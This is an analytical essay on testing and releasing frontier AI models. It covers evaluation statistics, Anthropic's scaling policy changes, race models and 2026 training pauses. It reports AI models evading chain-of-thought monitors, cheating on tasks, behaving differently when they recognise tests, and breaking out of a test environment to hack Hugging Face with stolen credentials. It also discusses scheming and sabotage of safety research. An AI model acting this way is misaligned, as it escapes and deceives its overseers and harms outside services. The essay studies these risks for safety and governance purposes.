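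SecureBio learned a good deal about GPT-5.5 in eight days. It ran four tests of biological knowledge, including one of 322 questions on practical virology, on which the model outscored every human expert who had taken it. It also tested the model on multi-step tasks such as designing DNA fragments and proteins. Three biologists spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the model directly.

SecureBio also got few usable results on the protein-design tasks, because the model refused so often. OpenAI had switched off its content filters to let testers study the underlying model, so they could not tell how reliably the public version would refuse dangerous requests. They did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the refusals.

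SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations. The model refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90%. The test already existed, so delaying the release by a few days could have been enough to get this kind of result beforehand.

### How far an approved model would fall behind

If capability doubles every four months, the frontier advances by a factor of 2^(T/4) during an approval that takes T months. A five-year approval spans 15 doublings, a factor of 32,768. A three-month review spans three quarters of a doubling, a factor of about 1.7. The table applies this formula to some of the periods from nuclear power and rail. It also shows the rise in Epoch's index at 14 points a year.

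| Time to approval | Comparable period | Doublings | Factor | Rise in Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | A short review | 0.75 | 1.7 | 3.5 points |
| 4 months | EU limit for a decision on new trackside rail equipment | 1 | 2 | 5 points |
| 18 months | New US limit for reactor applications | 4.5 | 23 | 21 points |
| 28 months | NuScale's second design | 7 | 128 | 33 points |
| 5 years | A long certification | 15 | 32,768 | 70 points |

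The quantity usually said to double is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If today's model could manage one-hour tasks, its successors after 15 doublings could manage tasks that take a person about 16 years of full-time work. Epoch's index rises in a straight line instead, and its 70 points over five years are more than twice the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro. On either measure, the newly approved model would be obsolete.

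Both calculations assume that the trend continues while the approval is pending, which nobody can know over five years. If capability doubled every eight months instead of every four, the five-year factor would fall from 32,768 to about 181. The three-month factor would fall only from 1.7 to 1.3, so the estimate for a short review is much less sensitive to the assumed pace. The calculations also assume that the developer submits a finished model and leaves it unchanged, and that rivals don't have to wait as well. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful or dangerous.

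Even a three-month wait would have a commercial cost. It is nearly twice the median time a model holds the lead, so the lead would typically change about twice during the wait. But the delayed model would then trail the leader by roughly the gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released seven weeks apart. Customers might well accept that gap, but few would buy a five-year-old model. The speed of releases is therefore a far stronger argument against certification that takes years than against independent review itself.

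### What a run of successful tests can show

If a model passes n independent trials with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate per trial is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 passes and no failures, for example, the tester can put the failure rate below about 1%. The rule follows from the probability that a model with failure rate p passes all n trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any p that makes this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

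People cannot run many trials in a few days. If SecureBio's biologists had spent ten minutes on each conversation, their 22 hours would have covered 132 conversations. Even with no failures, those conversations would only show that the failure rate was below about 2.3%.

Automated testing can produce much more evidence. OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety testing document that accompanies the model, reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. If 54,000 tasks had all been independent and free of failures, the rule would put the failure rate below one in 18,000. That would be reassuring for an everyday product, but a service handling a million such tasks a day could still fail 55 times a day.

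Demonstrating extreme reliability takes far more testing. One copy of a model running continuously for seven weeks without a failure would log 1,176 hours, enough to show a rate below about 2.6 failures per thousand hours. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 2.6 million copies running for the full seven weeks.

No manufacturer could fly that many test aircraft, but software is easier to copy. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 processor-hours on its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, an amount of computing that 10,000 processors could complete in about three days. For automated tests, more computing power can partly make up for having less time between releases.

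In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that statistical testing of life-critical software would take impractically long. They found that one apparent shortcut, extrapolating from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults, still required too much testing. They also examined running several separately written programs and comparing their answers. The combined failure rate is tiny if the programs fail independently, but nobody can confirm that independence by experiment at such low rates.

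Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using probabilities that a tester updates as evidence arrives. A tester who starts with almost no opinion about a program's reliability, and then sees it run for some time without failing, can give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Seven weeks without a failure would support roughly a 50% chance of another seven. To claim much more, the tester needs another source of confidence, such as knowledge of how the program works.

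Direct trials are impractical for catastrophes. By the rule of three, showing that a model meets the limit of one in ten million per year sketched by Buhl and colleagues would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Developers instead test for preconditions, such as whether a model knows how to make a weapon, and then have to argue from those results to the risk.

### Why trials of an AI model break the rule's assumptions

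The rule of three requires independent trials, but tests of a single model often probe the same weakness. If the 54,000 tasks fell into 500 kinds, and the model either passed or failed every task of a given kind, the test would contain only 500 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate would rise from one in 18,000 to one in 167. Failures in use would also come in groups, because every copy of the model has the same flaws. Nuclear engineers worry about backup systems that all run the same software for the same reason.

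The trials must also resemble actual use. An airliner's autopilot is used by trained pilots in conditions that engineers have described, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the general public uses AI, sometimes in ways nobody intended. Some users try to make it fail. A jailbreak that would turn up once in a million random prompts works almost every time for someone who already knows it, so the failure rate in random testing is a poor guide to an attacker's chance of success.

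A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. More trials of the same kind would not solve this, because even a million passes might show only that the model behaves well in tests it recognises.

Finally, a tester has to be able to tell a pass from a failure. METR (2026) had extensive access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a version without refusals, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). METR began to measure the model's time horizon, but found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. With more time, METR would have had more attempts to score, but would still have had to decide how to score them.

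Testing can still settle some questions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the tested settings. But he thinks there is now strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1, considers evaluations some of the industry's best evidence about safety.

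### Whether more time would be enough

Some of these gaps exist because evaluators lacked time. SecureBio knew how to test the refusals of GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and with 20 business days it might not have had to reduce the scope of its work on Astra. Other gaps exist because nobody knows which test would answer the question. A longer interval between releases would almost automatically fix the lack of time, but nobody can schedule the discovery of a new method the way a manufacturer schedules a flight test.

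Bloomfield and Rushby see the testing methods as the central difficulty. They write that random testing, attacks by expert testers and similar techniques deliver "very low confidence" because these techniques treat the model as a black box. Engineers need a theory that connects what they measured to what they want to know. If aircraft software passes a demanding set of tests without error, a tester can use an established theory of such tests to conclude that the program contains no unreachable code. A tester who finds that an AI model refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests has no comparable theory for predicting how it will respond to requests that nobody has tried.

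Their preferred arguments rule out a failure by design. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material, which is a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. The nearest equivalent for AI is the argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, but this gets harder to argue as models improve. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.5's ability to help experts plan remained a critical biosecurity consideration, partly because of uncertainty about how well the safeguards would hold. Once developers can no longer argue that a model is incapable, they have to show that the safeguards will work or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and both are harder to prove.

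Bloomfield and Rushby suggest surrounding the model with other components. A guard is a simpler program that checks the model's actions and blocks dangerous ones, and engineers can often assure it more strongly than the model. Guards work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Engineers can also add a second, differently built system and compare its answers with the model's. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this comparison to improve safety, but find it very difficult to say by how much, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave about independence.

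Evidence of safety can weaken as models improve. OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but found that Astra-class models could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers instructed them to. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. So the newer model may well be safer in ordinary use, while one method of checking its safety has become less dependable. An assessor would have to weigh both, and a count of passed tests reflects only the first.

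Greenblatt made the most explicit estimate of whether the methods will be ready in time. In January 2025 he estimated that if a company built AI within four years that outperformed top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, there was a less than 20% chance that the company could make a high-assurance safety case for it. By high assurance he meant something like a total risk below 0.25%, over the company's lifetime, that its AI would cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

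One of his reasons is security, because a thief who copied such a model could run it without the developer's safeguards. The safety case would therefore have to show that the model was safe from theft. Greenblatt thinks this would very likely require the highest level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, enough to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. He doubts that any company could reach that level within four years, especially without crippling its productivity. Reaching it would mainly take time and money, but the time would be spent building defences rather than reviewing evidence.

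His other main reason is scheming, in which an AI pursues its own aims while pretending to cooperate. He expects current tests to leave considerable doubt about whether an AI is scheming, since a schemer would try to pass them. If all the evidence were favourable, which he thinks is about 15% likely, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming to around 3%. The company would still need, by his estimate, to reduce the risk about thirteenfold to reach 0.25%. Measures that prevent a scheming AI from doing harm might help, but he sees perhaps a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without becoming hopelessly uncompetitive.

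These figures are one researcher's judgements, and they depend heavily on the strict threshold. Greenblatt considers a safety case for 5% risk more viable, though he thinks it would probably still need the same security. His distinction between safety and proof of safety applies at any threshold. A model could have an 80% chance of being harmless without anyone having enough evidence to be confident that it was. A formal safety case requires more than the confidence of the developer's own experts, because outsiders must be able to check the argument.

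Greenblatt's estimate is for a four-year deadline, so it does not rule out success by a company with more time. He also considers whether AI could speed up the research. On optimistic assumptions, a year with systems that triple the pace of research and another with systems that multiply it by ten would add about six years' worth of work, after he halves the total for delays and other losses. Five of those years would come from the more powerful systems, and the company would first need good evidence that those systems were not sabotaging the safety research.

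## Whether one developer's delay hands the lead to less careful ones

While a company waited for the high-assurance safety case that Greenblatt describes, its rivals would keep developing their models. Whether the delay made the world safer would depend on who took the lead and how careful they were.

The displacement argument has four steps. A careful developer that delays loses revenue, staff and its lead. A less careful developer then takes the lead. The careful developer can no longer study the most capable models or influence how others build theirs. As a result, total risk is higher than if it had not delayed. Any of these steps can fail. A short delay may do the developer little harm, the new leader may be just as careful as the old one, and a company in second place may still do valuable research.

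The AI developer Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Responsible developers would then lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for, so the argument is a forecast of how rivals would behave.

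### The escape clause

A responsible scaling policy states which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it must stop until those protections improve. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early explanation of the idea, discusses what would happen if cautious developers slowed down and incautious ones did not.

METR suggested an exception, later called the escape clause. A developer could continue scaling up its models if it believed that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including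 itself.

These conditions would discourage companies from using the exception, since a company that told a government its own product posed an immediate danger of catastrophe could hardly expect business to continue as normal. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

Anthropic included an exception in its first policy, in September 2023, and later widened it. Williams and Freund trace the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 assessment for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help defend against it. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's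 capability thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also invest significantly in making the case for US government action.

An ordinary competitor could meet the 2024 condition, so every commitment in the policy was conditional in principle. Even so, many people read the policy as a promise to pause. Anthropic had described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct the impression this gave.

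Greenblatt's reason for not pausing alone applies even without an emergency. He thinks a notably more responsible company could use its powerful AI to reduce the risk from other developers' systems, even if it lacked a high-assurance safety case for its own. A pause of many years would remove that opportunity. The plan's weakness is that the company would be relying on AI that might itself be scheming.

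Greenblatt also predicts that companies would probably continue even if they believed their own activities carried a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year. Some might pause if their leaders and staff persistently put the risk above 50%. He is discussing a company acting alone, and sets aside the case of a pause imposed on every major developer.

### How Anthropic's policy changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026, no longer implied that the company would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement.

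One problem was that Anthropic's capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a large laboratory trial left the question open. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Because Anthropic was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

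The political climate had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards future models would need. The announcement cites RAND's highest security level, which RAND calls "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes the stronger claim that some companies not far behind the frontier would see one developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He expects that if Anthropic stopped and tried to raise the alarm in the current political climate, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company in the lead may be better placed to propose a general slowdown than one that has dropped out.

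He does not name these rivals, so outsiders cannot check the claim, and he works for the company that would lose out by pausing. He can imagine circumstances that would justify Anthropic stopping alone, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise. He also argues that the old commitments put pressure on Anthropic's own risk assessments.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it now recommends protection against theft by well-resourced states for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The table compares the second version with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

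| Situation | Version 2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate safeguards for a more capable model are not ready | Anthropic pauses, subject to the escape clause | Anthropic commits to delay only in the two situations below |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | The commitment to pause applies | Anthropic delays a "highly capable" model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
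| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | The commitment to pause applies | Anthropic delays until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor is at or near the threshold with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | No commitment to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell what competitors are doing | The commitment to pause applies | No commitment to delay |

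The last row may matter most in practice. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and relax them only if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Developers keep much of their safety work and their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which situation it is in. That uncertainty left the old commitment in place but leaves Anthropic free to proceed under the new policy, although the company says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

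"Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed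 the threshold already.

Anthropic's promise to delay when in the lead could soon become relevant. It applies only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading US developers are often only a few months apart, so such evidence will be hard to find. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering another revision of the terms, intended to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

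Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3 at first but became more positive on closer study. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulatory action. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They prefer an honest statement of its constraints to a promise it would not keep, and they value the new public goals and regular risk reports. They think whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

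### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. If the winner chose s = 0.7, for example, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

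A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who succeeds when e = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own precautions.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and that e = 1. If the stronger team takes precautions of 0.5, its score is 0.3, and the weaker team can win with precautions just below 0.3. The stronger team can respond by cutting its own precautions. Both teams keep cutting until the stronger team's precautions equal its lead of 0.2, because the weaker team could then only tie by taking no precautions at all. The stronger team wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. In general, when capabilities are public, the winner's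 precautions equal its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive the average risk over all the capabilities that chance might produce. The table applies their formulas to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity, e | Highest possible capability, μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
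| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk falls when teams are less hostile to each other and when capability matters more than cutting corners (higher μ). Extra teams usually increase the risk, though they can reduce it when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable any team is, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer precautions.

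The model explains why racing developers cut corners, but gives only limited support to the displacement argument. All its teams have the same values, so none of them represents the careful developer whose lead the argument is meant to protect. The teams also cannot commit to precautions in advance, and doing so could change the result. If the stronger team in the example committed to full precautions, its score would be −0.2, and the weaker team could win with precautions just below 0.8, leaving a risk of only about 20%. But if the stronger team committed to precautions of only 0.3, the weaker team would win with just under 0.1, and the risk would rise from 80% to about 90%.

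These figures depend on the rival using the slack to be more careful. Karnofsky doubts that some real companies would. If a rival instead raced ahead with the same precautions as before, the original worry would return.

### When assurance lowers total risk

A simpler calculation can include developers that differ in how careful they are. Suppose that only the first developer to reach some dangerous capability matters, because its system will either cause a catastrophe or give the world lasting protection against later ones. A careful developer is first with probability p, and its system carries a risk c of catastrophe. Otherwise a less careful rival is first, and the risk is u. The total risk is pc + (1 − p)u.

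Assurance reduces the careful developer's risk from c to d, but the delay reduces its chance of being first from p to q. Total risk becomes qd + (1 − q)u. Assurance therefore lowers total risk if

q(u − d) > p(u − c).

The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| | Assurance helps a lot | Assurance helps a little |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's risk, u | 20% | 20% |
| Careful developer's risk without assurance, c | 10% | 5% |
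| Careful developer's risk with assurance, d | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of being first without assurance, p | 50% | 50% |
| Total risk without assurance | 15% | 12.5% |
| Chance of being first with assurance, q, must stay above | About 28% | About 47% |

The careful developer can give up 22 percentage points of its chance of being first before total risk rises if assurance helps a lot, but only about three if it helps a little. The displacement argument is strongest when the developer is already much safer than its rivals and further checks would reduce its risk only slightly. If the developer is as risky as its rivals (c = u), any reduction in its own risk lowers the total as long as it still has some chance of being first.

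These limits can also be expressed as time, counting only delays in reaching the capability. Suppose that without assurance the two developers would reach the capability within six months of each other about two-thirds of the time, and that the gap follows a bell curve centred on zero. The careful developer could then be delayed by up to about three and a half months without raising total risk when assurance helps a lot, but only about two weeks when it helps a little. A four-week review that held up the whole project would lower total risk in the first case and raise it in the second. With a three-year delay, the careful developer would have almost no chance of being first, and total risk would be about 20% in both cases.

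The result changes if every developer adds risk independently. That assumption would be more realistic if each powerful system could cause a catastrophe and the first one did not protect the world from the rest. Total risk would then be 1 − (1 − c)(1 − u), regardless of who came first. Assurance would reduce the total from 28% to 21.6% in the example where it helps a lot, and would still reduce it from 24% to 23.2% in the example where it helps a little.

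Delay could still do harm in this version by making the rival less safe, for instance if the careful developer could no longer produce safety research that the rival would have adopted. If assurance helps a lot, the rival's risk would have to rise from 20% to more than about 26.5% to cancel the benefit. If it helps a little, a rise to about 20.8% would be enough. So when being first is not decisive, the argument against delay depends on the claim about lost research and influence, which needs its own evidence.

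Some misuse fits neither calculation. A criminal seeking help with a weapon could choose whichever available model had the weakest safeguards. Once a careless rival has released a sufficiently capable model, extra safeguards on a careful developer's model might do little to reduce the danger. But delaying the careful developer's model would not increase the danger either, unless the delay changed what the rival did.

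### Whether the careful developer is really more careful

Estimating c and u takes judgement, and the developers making those judgements have an obvious interest in the result. Greenblatt expects the leaders of a responsible company to agree that it should not pause, partly because they will probably think better of the company than he does. He expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason in much the same way.

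Suppose two developers each believe their own risk is 5%, that assurance would reduce it to 4%, and that the other's risk is 20%. Each will conclude that almost any delay would raise total risk. If both actually carry a risk of 12%, both are wrong, because either could accept a long delay to make its system safer without raising total risk. Evidence about developers' safety from someone with no stake in the race would therefore be more useful than a developer's opinion of its own safety.

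Which rival would take the lead also matters. In Mathur's account of Amodei's essay, Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, so a careful US developer that lost three months would probably fall behind another US company first. The relevant value of u would then be that company's risk, not the risk of the least careful developer in the world. A delay of several years could let many more developers overtake it.

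### Whether others would follow

Developers have copied each other's safety practices before, which weakens the argument's assumption that rivals' behaviour is fixed. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with such frameworks, and governments had drawn on them for laws and rules in California, New York and the EU. Some companies also added classifiers that block help with biological weapons, much as Anthropic had.

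These examples show that a developer can influence its rivals by acting first. They are weaker evidence about pausing, because publishing a framework or adding a classifier is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run. A developer can also influence its rivals to be less careful. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting its new reporting measures.

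Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the pressure on companies to adopt more responsible practices a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, caution can attract staff as well as drive them away, which weakens the claim that a careful developer must lose talent. His evidence comes from his own recruiting experience and concerns practices that didn't stop Anthropic from competing.

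Amodei admits that his strategy involves a tension. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. The displacement argument usually counts the influence a company would lose by falling behind but leaves out the pressure on rivals that a pause would remove. Amodei says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, so he does not treat every loss of ground as fatal.

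He also thinks the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This is hard to reconcile with the remark "you can't do safety from second place", which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, attributes to the company in a list of complaints reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If safety work is only less effective from second place, that loss should be weighed against the benefits of delay. Falling behind would be the disaster the remark implies only if safety work became nearly impossible.

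The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call in autumn 2026 for frontier developers to slow down voluntarily. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. A company can sincerely support a joint slowdown and still race ahead if a rival stops alone, so developers' actions during past model delays are better evidence than these statements.

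### Rules that bind every developer

A law that bound every developer would keep the careful ones from losing ground to the rest. In the example where assurance helps a lot, suppose it reduced the careful developer's risk from 10% to 2% and the rival's from 20% to 10%, and delayed both equally. Each would still have a 50% chance of being first, and total risk would fall from 15% to 6%. If only the careful developer did the assurance, total risk would be at least 11%, even if the work caused no delay.

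Williams and Freund argue from Anthropic's own reasoning that if collective action is the main problem, the company should push harder for regulation. In March 2026, they thought its efforts lagged behind what that reasoning required. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* similarly argues that voluntary action is not enough and that regulation is the most realistic approach if the risk is large.

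By November Amodei was proposing legislation. His outline includes risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators embedded in companies, and limits on the pace of frontier development and on AI that improves itself. According to Mathur, regulators could block a model's internal training or use as well as its public release. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he wants developers to slow down enough to proceed safely.

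A national law would not fully address his worry about other countries. It would not change the order of the companies it covers, but it would give foreign developers time to catch up. If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, a three-month delay for every US company would use up a quarter to a half of the American lead. Certification that took several years would use up all of it, unless foreign developers had to wait as well. Amodei's earlier plan therefore included both coordination with China on safety and export controls.

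Karnofsky thinks that some companies would welcome the chance to get ahead, so he does not see the present race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer joint restraint but fears that the other will cheat. If he is right, enforcement matters more than trust, because a promise to stop if others stop would have no effect on a company that wanted to race anyway.

### Marginal risk and falling standards

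Without such rules, a developer can argue that its model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what rivals have already created, is small. Anthropic's policy allows this argument, with conditions. If Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how that affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, must both approve the report.

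These conditions are looser than those METR proposed in 2023, which would have required a developer to exhaust the alternatives before continuing. Anthropic only has to describe its efforts. It does promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. But its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate, so the policy depends heavily on how honestly they apply the rules.

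The argument can also lower standards step by step. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model adds two percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe. The fifth developer can truthfully say that its rivals account for four times as much risk as it does. But the total has still reached ten percentage points, and each release has added to the background risk against which the next is judged. Similarly, if one developer weakens its safeguards, another can weaken its own and claim that the difference is small, even if neither would have chosen the lower standard for the industry.

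Williams and Freund see a related danger in a promise to pause that includes an escape clause. A developer that wanted to proceed would have an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. An absolute limit on risk would prevent standards from gradually declining in this way, but if only one developer observed the limit, it would again have to stop whenever it could not meet it.

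## What happened when developers delayed models in 2026

If the displacement argument is right, a developer that holds back a model should lose customers, staff or its place at the frontier to rivals. Several developers delayed models or training in 2026, and their experience is evidence of what delays do, at least short ones.

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This was the longest delay with known dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in the meantime, and its GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch AI's index at the end of June. But Anthropic stayed in the market during the delay, releasing Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

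Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude even longer, by roughly six months, because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. The company had no existing customers to lose, and it later reached the frontier despite the delay.

The delays since July have mostly affected training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

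| Delay | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra might be dangerous in cybersecurity | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research; updates to GPT-5.6 the same month |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | The same | At least until 26 August | One large reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
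| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Security tests |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Open-ended | Release | Service on existing models |
| Anthropic's next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January | Pretraining | Smaller-scale research |
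| Anthropic's new releases | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Until the classifiers improve | General release of new frontier models | Service on existing models |

### The July letter and OpenAI's August pause

In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They asked people to prepare for a possible slowdown (thezvi, *The Pacing of the Frontier*), which is a smaller request than slowing down immediately. Much of the debate that followed was about when a slowdown would be wise.

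The question became more urgent the same month. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. thezvi adds that for months OpenAI had trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it discovered this only after the attack.

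OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for some runs, such as those that could execute code. It announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August. The reasons were the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them itself and extend its monitoring.

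OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, when Campus Technology published *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before going ahead. It said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Customers would have had trouble noticing OpenAI's two-week pause. The company updated two GPT-5.6 models in August and began to release Astra in early September. The pause did not leave it short of demand. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. Some of the people it turned away may have gone to rivals, but the cause was the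 shortage of computing power.

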